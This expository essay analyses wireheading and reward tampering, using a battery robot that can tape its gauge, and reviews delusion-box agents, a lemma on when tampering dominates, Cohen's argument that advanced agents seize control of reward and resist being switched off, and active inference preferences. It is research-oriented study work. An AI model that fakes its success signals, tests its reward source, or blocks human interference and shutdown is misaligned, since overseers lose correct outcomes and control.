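# Wireheading and self-deception in agents that see only their own sensory signals

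## What does an agent have to go on if it sees only its own signals?

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent changes the signal that reports success but leaves the world as it was. In experiments in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat and sleep. AI safety researchers fear that machines that learn by reward could do something similar, while researchers who model living creatures have to explain why most creatures do not. In January 2026, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez raised a question relevant to both groups in *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, using the standard AI safety example of a machine whose one goal is to fill the world with paperclips. The machine cannot observe the number of paperclips directly and has only its camera images and what it computes from them. Vazquez Nuñez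 asked what stops it from plugging the cameras into a simulator that shows endless paperclips.

Vazquez Nuñez suggests that people's conflicting preferences protect them from this. Whether that or any other protection works depends on what information such an agent has.

### The world, the sensors and the inside

The usual model of a reward-seeking agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step the world is in an *external state* s, which the agent can only infer. The agent picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the sensors produce an *observation* o with probability O(o | s′, a). An observation is any sensor reading, including readings of the agent's own body. The agent's *internal state* is everything it then stores or computes, such as beliefs, needs and reward values. To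 infer external states from observations, the agent needs a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how external states and its own actions produce observations.

An invented example illustrates these symbols. A robot starts each period with a 10% chance that its battery is full. Its gauge reads "full" or "not full" and is right 95% of the time, whichever state the battery is in. The robot can charge, which leaves the battery with an 80% chance of being full. Or it can tape the gauge so that it reads "full" for that period whatever the battery's state. Taping doesn't change the battery, so the chance that it is full stays at 10%. The battery counts as an external state, even though it is inside the robot's casing, because the robot knows about it only through the gauge. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats the body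 as part of the "environment" and only the brain as internal.

Active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as two ways of bringing observations into line with an agent's model, makes the same division using a Markov blanket. The blanket is a set of states between inside and outside. Once these states are known, knowing the internal states adds no information about the external ones. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, split the blanket into sensory states and active states. External states cause sensory states, which influence internal states, and internal states cause active states, which influence the world. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), such a blanket exists if external states directly influence only sensory states and internal states directly influence only active ones.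 In a single cell, according to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), the sensory states are the surface of the membrane and the active states include the actin filaments beneath it.

Charging and taping fit this picture equally well. In both cases, the robot acts through its active states and then gets a reading of "full". The partition doesn't specify what the reading is for, so somebody has to say that before either option can count as cheating.

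### Two rewards, and the ways they come apart

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) distinguishes two reward functions. The *implemented reward* is what the agent receives, and it depends only on observations. The *intended reward* depends on the true external state; the agent never sees it, but the designer uses it to judge the outcome. For the robot, let the implemented reward be 1 when the gauge reads "full" and the intended reward be 1 when the battery is full, with each 0 otherwise. An animal has no designer, so the standard for judging the outcome is survival. Its implemented reward may be a *homeostatic reward*, equal to the reduction of a drive, where the drive measures how far bodily needs are from their set points. But the animal, too, can detect that distance only through its sensors.

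*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the implemented reward while failing the intended one, by any route. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by calling a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Many reward hacks involve no false signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race. The agent really did hit the targets, but the designers had chosen a poor thing to count. The same paper gives a hypothetical case in which the signal is false, where a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

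*Tampering* is an action that changes the signal, or what computes it, without making the change in the world that the signal should indicate. *Wireheading* is reward hacking by tampering with one's own reward or sensory channel. Africa and Ting formalize this within the POMDP. A task-focused action affects the observation only through the state, so O(o | s′, a) reduces to O(o | s′). Charging the battery meets this condition, but taping the gauge doesn't, because it changes what the gauge reads for a given state of the battery.

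But the tape is also part of the world. If s′ describes everything, including the tape, then the relation between state and reading has not changed. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) noticed this problem with an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define tampering by the relation between observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. They count only changes beyond an intended range, since a robot that turns its head also changes how the room maps onto its pixels, and that is acceptable. In their toy example, an agent should push diamonds to a goal area but is rewarded for the diamonds it sees there. It can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to part of the lens, and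 the fakes stay in its view when it moves to the goal.

The definition of tampering includes a judgement about what the designer wanted, so some cases are hard to classify. *Defining AI wireheading*, a forum post, gives examples using an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. Rewriting its own reward counter is clearly wireheading, and so is setting all the world's barometers to read high. The post also counts building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air. The author is less sure about filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be a failure but perhaps not wireheading, because the pressure really would rise.

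Authors also deliberately define the terms differently. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe wireheading with a "self-delusion function", which takes the true reward and returns the reward the agent sees. If a sensor has been altered to always report 1, the function returns 1 for every input. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, another forum post, uses the word only for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. The table applies five usages to the tape.

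| Work | What "wireheading" covers | Is taping the gauge wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and Hutter | Subverting evidence or reward | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Tampering with the program that computes reward, or with its output | No, it is tampering with the program's input |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Tampering with the reward signal itself | No, same reason |
| *Defining AI wireheading* | A cluster of cases that includes faked barometers | Yes |
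| Africa and Ting | Manipulating the measurement process, observations included | Yes |

The meaning of "reward hacking" also varies. Africa and Ting use it for the broad category that includes wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it as a synonym for specification gaming and excludes all tampering. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying another's homework to get the mark.

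The narrow usages reflect a real difference. An agent can fake the inputs to its reward whenever the reward depends on incomplete observations. It can rewrite the reward program or the reward register only if that program or register is in a part of the world its actions can affect.

### Signals alone do not show which signals to trust

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, even a clever agent cannot tell that something is wrong with the shower. Their agent is better off than the battery robot because it sees the state of the world perfectly, and only the reward it observes may be corrupt. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any true reward function has a mirror image in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. For any corruption of the signal, there is also a matching corruption that flips the mirrored reward back and then corrupts it as before. The two worlds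 therefore produce the same observed rewards in every state, so the agent behaves the same in both. The more true reward it collects in one world, the less it collects in the other.

From this they derive a lower bound on regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. In the shower example, the robot may suspect that the "shower reward" is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, it has just as much reason to suspect the cake reward.

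Everitt and colleagues rightly call the result unsurprising, because the theorem allows every conceivable corruption, so signals need not have any connection to the world. The theorem is useful because it shows that an agent can tell a good signal from a bad one only if it starts with some assumption about how signals arise, for instance that certain states are safe from corruption. The agent's generative model must therefore contain something that the signals did not supply.

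### Free energy as a stand-in for surprisal

In active inference, the agent's generative model both interprets its signals and provides the measure by which they are scored. That measure starts from *surprisal*, −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. Buckley and colleagues use the example of a fish, which typically finds itself in water and does not survive long elsewhere. On this argument, a creature that keeps its surprisal low tends to stay where it can live. Surprisal has little to do with the feeling of surprise. It is always relative to a model, so they note that p(o) should strictly be written p(o | m), where m stands for the agent.

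The probability p(o) can be hard to compute because it is a sum over every external state that could have produced the reading, p(o) = Σ p(o | s) p(s). For the battery, this sum has two terms. As the number of possible states grows, the number of calculations may grow exponentially, and with continuous quantities the sum becomes an integral that may have no exact solution. The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' theorem, so an agent that cannot compute its surprisal cannot compute the correct belief p(s | o) either.

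The way round comes from a method in statistics called variational Bayes. The agent keeps a guess q(s) about the external state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the distance from the guess to the correct belief:

KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s|o) )

Now replace p(s|o) by p(s,o) / p(o). Since q(s) sums to one, the term ln p(o) comes out of the sum:

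KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s,o) ) + ln p(o)

The remaining sum is the *variational free energy*, F. Rearranged, this is

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than surprisal, and the two are equal when the guess is exactly the correct belief. The advantage of F is that, written as the sum, it contains only the agent's guess and its own model with the actual reading filled in. But McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) point out in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* that F is also a sum over all possible world states, and in general not much easier to handle than exact inference. It becomes practical when the form of the guess is restricted, for example to a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Their own demonstration agent has a one-bit sensor and a one-bit motor and lives on a ring of cells, a world small enough that it doesn't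 need free energy.

The battery robot could do so too, and its case makes the bound easy to check. Suppose that it has not yet charged, the gauge has no tape on it, and the reading is "full". The model gives this reading a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the surprisal is 1.97. The correct probability that the battery is full is then 0.095 / 0.14, or 68%. If the robot ignores the gauge and stays at 10%, F is 2.70. If it becomes certain that the battery is full, F is 2.35. At 68%, F is 1.97, and no change in belief can lower it further.

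To lower its score further, the robot needs a different reading. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' terms, perception changes internal states to shrink the divergence, while action changes active states, which alters the surprisal. The robot's model gives "not full" a probability of 0.86 and a surprisal of only 0.15, so an empty battery scores better than a full one. The goal of a full battery has to be added separately as a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over observations or states that the agent acts to make true. Active inference therefore compares plans using another score, *expected free energy*, which combines preferred outcomes with expected information.

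An agent that computes its score from its own beliefs can also go wrong through *self-deception*, which means holding a false belief because it improves the agent's internal score, not because the evidence supports it. Variational free energy penalizes the crude form of this, as the 2.35 for unearned certainty shows, at least as long as the generative model itself is not distorted.

### Having only internal evidence does not make a goal internal

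Vazquez Nuñez writes that the paperclip machine "only has internal reference", and that it could therefore represent its goal as observing a world full of paperclips. That is possible, but it does not follow that the machine must do so, because an agent's beliefs and goals can refer to things it has only indirect access to. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a spider that feels only vibrations in its web but infers from them that a fly is present. Similarly, q(s) is a pattern inside the agent, but s ranges over states of the world.

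Suppose the robot has taped the gauge so that it reads "full", and remembers doing so. It now assigns probability 1 to the gauge reading "full" and probability 0.1 to the battery being full. A robot that wants the reading has all it wants, while one with the same observations and beliefs that wants a full battery has gained nothing. Designs that tie goals to the world rely on this difference between wanting a reading and wanting what it measures.

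An agent's access to its own signals does not guarantee that they refer to the outside world. McGregor and colleagues note that one can study their agent while something like Descartes' malicious demon feeds it arbitrary inputs, and it should still act sensibly by its own standards. The Markov blanket does not settle what the internal states are about either. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes blankets used as a modelling tool, which can support limited philosophical conclusions, from blankets understood as real boundaries in nature, which can support more but need strong theoretical assumptions. A commentary on that paper, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind is the right tool for deciding between internalism and externalism, which disagree about whether the mind depends only on what is inside the agent.

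Engineers face the same uncertainty in practice. Suppose a robot has learned its goal with the gauge as its only sensor and has never come across tape. Every reading it has had then fits both "keep the battery full" and "keep the gauge on full".

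## When does faking the signal beat doing the task?

A robot whose only goal is to make its battery gauge read "full" can tamper with the gauge or charge the battery, which usually raises the reading too. Which option is better for the robot depends on how reliably each one works, how far ahead the robot looks and exactly what it scores. Theorists have mostly worked this out for ideal agents, which make the best possible use of everything they know. Trained agents may behave differently, and much of the dispute over wireheading is about how differently.

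### The delusion box

The ideal agent in most of this work is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards programs that contradict what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This requires more computation than any computer could provide, so AIXI's failures can't be blamed on a lack of intelligence. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

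*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the world. The box is a function that turns each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. The agent writes this function itself, so each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary act in the world. The tape on the robot's gauge is a delusion box that can run only one program. Ring and Orseau's box starts by passing every observation through unchanged, and the agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. But they assume that the agent has later explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as their arguments need.

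They then compared four agents that differ in what they score and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number contained in each observation | Sets the number to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal |
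| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses of the next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number and weight of possible worlds it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learner, Ring and Orseau calculated how sure it must be before it turns to the box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being there, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Programming the box earns at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and can't be negative if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). That figure is generous, since it credits honest work with the full reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

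P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

A battery robot that charges honestly expects a reward of 0.77 per period, because charging fills the battery 80% of the time and the gauge is right 95% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). It would switch to the box once it was 81% sure the box existed, and perhaps earlier. If honest charging earned no reward, being 50% sure would be enough.

The goal-seeker may need much less confidence that a box exists before trying it. It halves the value of success for every step of delay, so it gains a lot from a shortcut. Suppose doing the task takes ten steps, but a string of three observations would satisfy the goal. The box is then worth trying at any probability above 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. The prediction-seeker switches to the box once it believes that one is more likely than not to exist, because a constant signal avoids the prediction errors that a complicated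 world causes.

The knowledge-seeker is the exception because it learns only from observations it couldn't foresee. It wrote the program in the box, so it knows what the box will show. At most, it can learn from the box that its world contains one. To find out which such world it is in, it has to let the real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent of the four behaves as designed, and that it may suit artificial general intelligence best.

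That recommendation goes further than the argument. Ring and Orseau give "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to act similarly. It is also unclear what this agent would be useful for. A battery robot that sought knowledge might charge the battery to see what happens, then run it flat for the same reason. It avoids the box because fake readings can't give it knowledge, but it would have equally little interest in keeping the battery full if it could predict the reading.

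The three agents that use the box use it differently. The reinforcement learner overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau point out that the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. That could matter a good deal once something in the world can destroy them.

### A proof that tampering wins

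Africa and Ting replace the box with an ordinary tampering action in a POMDP and prove a short lemma about it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, smaller than 1, shrinks the value of a reward for every period the agent has to wait for it. The lemma has three assumptions:

- One tampering action brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every task action brings an expected reward of at most r, where r is below 1.
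- The tampering action is available in every state.

Under these assumptions, tampering beats every task action in every state, by at least 1 − r.

The proof starts with an agent that tampers in every period. It collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No policy can collect more, because no period can pay more than 1. So this is the value of the best policy from any state whatsoever. Now let the agent take a task action once and behave as well as possible afterwards. It gets at most r now, and at most the same maximum from the next period on:

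r + γ / (1 − γ)

Subtracting the second total from the first gives

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

which is above zero because r is below 1.

For the battery robot, r is 0.77. With a discount factor of 0.9, taping in every period is worth 10. Charging once and then always taping is worth 0.77 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.77, which is 0.23 less. Always charging is worth 7.7. But under the intended reward, which counts full batteries, always charging is worth 8 and always taping is worth 1.

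Africa and Ting's second assumption is stronger than their proof needs. It requires the cap on task reward, r, to hold in every state that a task action can lead to. One of those states is a full battery, where an honest gauge reads "full" 95% of the time, so r is 0.95 and the lemma guarantees a gap of only 0.05. With a perfect gauge, a full battery would give a reward of exactly 1 and the assumption would fail. But the proof only needs a cap on the average reward over the states the action may lead to, which is 0.77, so one can safely weaken the assumption and keep the larger gap.

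The assumptions already contain nearly all of this result. For an agent that looks only one period ahead, γ is 0 and the lemma reduces to "1 is more than r", which follows directly from the first two assumptions. For an agent that looks further ahead, the proof must also rule out that a task action makes up for its lower reward by taking the agent somewhere better. The third assumption does this, because an agent that can earn 1 everywhere has nowhere better to go. This is also why the discount factor drops out of the gap.

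So the lemma is useful as a list of assumptions an engineer could change, but it isn't a discovery about how agents behave. A language model that grades its own answers and gets the grade as its reward meets all three assumptions almost by construction. Africa and Ting then trained two small models that way.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Suppose the tape sometimes falls off before the gauge is read. The robot then gets the reading of an uncharged battery, which is "full" only 14% of the time. If the tape holds with probability p, taping earns p + 0.14(1 − p) per period, which beats the 0.77 from charging only if p is above 73%. Even if the tape always held, the robot would charge if taping took effort worth more than 0.23 of reward. An agent that can tamper will therefore still do the task if tampering is unreliable enough or takes enough effort compared with the task.

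If the charger and the gauge are both perfect, charging also earns 1, and the robot has no reason to prefer either charging or taping over the other. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties alphabetically. If the robot did the same, its choice would depend on how its actions were labelled. A tiny penalty for either action would make it choose the other. An imperfect agent gains less from tampering as it gets better at its task, but under the lemma's other assumptions it still gains something.

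The third assumption is probably the least realistic, because a real agent usually has to fetch the tape. Suppose the tape is in a storeroom and the robot can't charge on the way there, so it earns 0.14 per period while it travels. Once it has the tape, it can use it permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth making if it takes two periods but not if it takes three. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth making if it takes up to 30. Patience made no difference in the lemma, but here it affects whether the trip is worthwhile, so a long-term planner will pursue opportunities to tamper that a short-sighted one rightly ignores.

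In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) list six things an agent could tamper with (its reward, observation and belief, and the function that produces each). They argue that an agent has a reason to tamper only with those that feed into its reward. They tested reward and observation tampering in AIXIjs, a platform that simulates scaled-down versions of AIXI on a grid, where an agent could tamper by stepping on a blue tile. Agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently headed for the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity.

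Taking the tape away after the robot has used it is a poor deterrent. The robot gets a reward of 1 for as long as the tape lasts and then goes back to getting 0.77, so it loses nothing by trying. Switching the robot off would be a stronger deterrent, because it would then also lose the reward it gets from doing the task.

All these calculations also assume that the agent knows what the tape does. A robot that has never come across tape can't tell whether its reward depends on the battery's charge or the gauge's reading.

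### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent wouldn't stay in this uncertainty for long. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already warned in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. The 2022 paper adds an account of how the agent comes to see the opportunity, which Cohen explained step by step in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

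In a thought experiment that favors the designers, they have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. They point a camera at the box, software reads the number off the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The designers have therefore chosen a good measure, and the agent's history contains no false readings.

But the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Its reward may be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number that the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. The two numbers have always been equal. To test which model is right, the agent could hold a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

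Cohen needs six assumptions to get to his conclusion:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes into account what information is worth.
- It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Experiments are cheap.
- If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some way of taking lasting control of its reward probably exists.
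- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, people included, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the sheet of paper. The last two are included because the sheet is not enough for an agent with a long horizon. People would object and take it down, or switch the agent off. When one of the hosts suggested that an agent could more easily rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, Cohen replied that it would still have to stop people from interfering afterwards. In his view, the agent keeps finding uses for more resources because each one makes its future reward slightly more certain. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item on the paper, the three authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing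 food.

This makes the argument rather all-or-nothing. The hosts asked whether a moderately advanced agent might do something similar on a smaller scale. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that can't win gets switched off if it does anything that looks bad, so open tampering is a poor plan. If he is right, good behaviour from weaker agents is little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

The battery robot allows a rough estimate of when an experiment is worthwhile. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its reward follows the gauge or the battery itself, and can settle the question by taping the gauge once. If the reward follows the battery, the robot loses 0.7 in expected reward during the trial, because a charged battery is full 80% of the time and an uncharged one 10%. If the reward follows the gauge, the robot can keep taping, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it gains 2.3 more than it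 would from a lifetime of charging. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the robot gives the gauge hypothesis a probability above 0.7 / (0.7 + 2.3), or 23%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the possible gain is 23 and the threshold falls to 3%, so a patient agent should test the hypothesis even if it seems unlikely. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for an agent that plans only a few rewards ahead, because an experiment takes up too much of the time it cares about.

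The third assumption, about what the agent finds plausible beforehand, looks like the weakest. No past observation favours either model, so the agent's choice between them depends on how plausible it found each one at the start. Cohen says the assumption holds in some settings and not in others. It fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while its rival has to include the planet Earth, a computer on it and a way to influence that computer by moving pawns. A program that plans rationally would spend no time on the rival. Cohen thinks this protection disappears when an agent does economically useful work in the real world, because the agent then needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, and the proximal model requires little more.

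One of the hosts asked whether designers could block the proximal model during training by holding up the paper themselves and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined a button for this purpose, but the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees except when somebody presses the button. Enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen didn't know whether that would work and wanted people to look into it. His third assumption is therefore still a guess about the biases of systems that nobody has built, though for a patient agent the guess doesn't have to be very accurate, given the 3% figure.

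Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the first assumption some support by extending an earlier theorem about agents that are close to optimal over a general range of tasks. Such an agent must contain enough knowledge of its environment for an outsider to reconstruct the environment approximately, just by querying the agent. The earlier theorem covered only deterministic agents that observe their whole environment, and Cifuentes removes both restrictions. But an agent can know how its environment works without having any belief about where its reward comes from, so this supports only part of what Cohen needs.

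The experiment with the paper shows the agent that the number it receives depends on what the camera records. If the agent treats that number as defining what it should pursue, it has learned something about its goal. A robot whose goal is a full battery would learn only that the gauge is easy to fool, and it would go back to charging. Cohen's agent is the first kind, because he defines it as a program that picks actions to maximize the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues look for solutions by changing what the agent maximizes. Ordinary training may not produce reward maximizers in the first place.

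### Trained agents may not pursue reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default. During training, reward strengthens whatever led up to it. If a robot has always earned its reward by charging, training has strengthened its tendency to charge, and this doesn't require the robot to want reward or even have a concept of it.

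The battery robot can make this precise. Suppose it tapes the gauge with probability π and charges otherwise, so that its expected reward in one period is J = π + 0.77(1 − π). Training adjusts a number θ inside the robot, where π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), in whichever direction raises J. The strength of the push towards taping is the slope

dJ/dθ = 0.23 × π(1 − π)

The 0.23 is the gap from the dominance lemma, so the advantage of tampering does affect training, but how much depends on how often the robot already tapes. If the robot tapes half the time, the slope is 0.0575. If it tapes once in a thousand periods, the slope is about 250 times smaller. If it never tapes, the slope is zero, so training cannot find the optimal policy that the lemma describes, and the robot can go on charging forever.

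The same formula shows where the protection ends. If the robot happens to tape the gauge now and then during training, each success makes the next a little more likely, and the habit can grow even if the robot has no concept of reward. By Turner's definition, the robot might never become a reward optimizer, because it might keep taping the gauge after this stopped bringing reward, but its owner would still consider it wireheading. In a large neural network, where the same parameters control behaviour in many situations, a habit of cheating on one task could also carry over to tasks where the agent had never cheated.

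In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and don't use a model of the world to plan for reward. He names two of them, PPO and REINFORCE, and Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train their models. Cohen's finding, according to LawZero's biography *Michael Cohen*, is about advanced algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world. If a program is written to predict the reward of each plan and carry out the best one, reward is its target by design. Turner and Cohen can both be right because their claims cover different kinds of algorithms.

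Cohen and Turner still disagree about what very capable trained agents will be like. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to Turner's essay by saying that an agent could hardly get far more reward than any person without trying to. This is less decisive than it sounds, because a chess program beats everyone by trying to win at chess, and Cohen himself says that such a program has no use for the concept of a computer that scores its games. He would say the program believes that reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. He prefers his own because it shows how strongly the agent must lean towards the intended goal from the start. Even if he is right about that, long training on real tasks might produce such a leaning.

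Part of the confusion comes from the word "optimize". Skalse and colleagues use it to mean running a search, such as gradient descent, that tends to move towards higher-scoring policies, whether or not it reaches the best one. In that sense, training optimizes reward even when the trained agent pursues something else. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* separates training from the selection of actions. An agent whose training has stopped only selects actions, and its habits no longer change. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both processes happen at once, so tampering that it later discovers by chance can still change its behavior.

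Cohen's better reply concerns agents that have to find out what their task is. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. It can't rely on habits from training to know what counts as success in a new game, so it has to treat something it observes, most likely the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing, and form hypotheses about what raises that score. Whether or not anyone calls the score "reward", the agent now uses an observation to guide its actions. In an environment that allows more kinds of action than a video game, it may be able to change that observation directly.

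## Can an agent that minimises free energy fake its own success?

Active inference agents do not need a reward signal because they have prior preferences. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, describe these preferences as an optimism bias in the agent's model, which assigns a higher probability to the sensations the agent prefers. The agent therefore finds plans that lead to those sensations more plausible, and it acts on the most plausible plans.

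This takes reward out of the theory, but often not out of the agents that people build. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers who put such agents into standard reinforcement-learning environments commonly treat the reward signal as an observation the agent prefers. Such an agent pursues the same number as a reinforcement learner and presumably has the same reasons to tamper with it. How preferences are specified therefore matters a great deal for tampering, but Torresan and colleagues complain that the question has had hardly any attention.

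### How the agent ranks its plans

The agent considers a set of plans, each a sequence of actions π. It predicts what each plan would lead to and gives the plan a score, the expected free energy G. For one future period,

G = KL[ q(o|π) || C(o) ] + Σ q(s|π) H[ p(o|s) ]

The first term, the *risk*, measures how far the readings the agent expects under the plan, q(o|π), are from its prior preference, C(o). The second term, the *ambiguity*, is the noise that would remain in the readings if the agent knew the external state, averaged over the states it expects. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero if only one outcome is possible. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

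The other version of G puts the preference on external states, so the risk becomes KL[ q(s|π) || C(s) ] and the ambiguity stays the same. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) lists both versions among four formulations in use. According to Torresan and colleagues, preferences go on observations if the agent sees the world only partially, and on states if it sees everything. This convention puts the preference on the signal in exactly the cases where the signal may not match the state. In their own grid-navigation experiment, the agents see everything, so a faked reading can't arise.

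For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the future periods to get a total, G. It then weights each plan by e^(−G), adjusted for how well the plan fits what it has observed so far, and usually takes the action whose plans have the most combined weight.

### What a change of belief cannot do

An agent can't improve its score for a reading it has already received by believing something more convenient. The score is its variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal of the reading, whatever the agent believes. For example, when a robot's battery gauge reads "not full", the surprisal is 0.15, but a robot that persuades itself the battery is full anyway has a free energy of 5.30, which is a worse score.

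The bound applies to a fixed reading and a fixed model. The agent can't change the reading just by thinking, because internal states don't influence sensory states in the partition used in Friston's *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019). It has to act. Wanting a plan to succeed also doesn't make the agent expect success, at least in the scheme that Torresan and colleagues set out, where the agent forms beliefs about each plan's consequences by minimising free energy separately for that plan. But it can still choose a plan whose consequences include a false reading.

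### Acting on the sensor

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent with preferences to a "crooked scientist", who expects the world to behave in a certain way and then intervenes to make it do so. This is harmless in the paper's simulation, where an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to reach a target and prefers not to step on closed squares. In some runs, each visit makes a square more likely to be open, so the agent's walking creates a path of squares that really are open. But a crooked scientist could also tamper with the instrument, for example by taping the gauge.

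Give the robot a preference of 0.99 for the reading "full" and 0.01 for "not full". If it charges, it expects "full" with probability 0.77, so

risk = 0.77 ln(0.77/0.99) + 0.23 ln(0.23/0.01) = −0.19 + 0.72 = 0.53

The gauge is right 95% of the time in either state, which gives

ambiguity = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20

and G is 0.73. If it tapes, "full" is certain. The risk is ln(1/0.99) = 0.01, the ambiguity is zero and G is 0.01, so the robot tapes.

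Now move the preference from the reading to the battery, again at 0.99. Charging leaves the battery full with probability 0.8, so

risk = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = −0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43

With the same ambiguity, G is 0.63. Under the tape the battery is full with probability 0.1, and

risk = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) = −0.23 + 4.05 = 3.82

Taping still has no ambiguity, so G is 3.82 and the robot charges. The table adds a third plan, doing nothing.

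| Plan | Ambiguity | G if it prefers the reading "full" | G if it prefers a full battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Tape | 0 | 0.01 | 3.82 |
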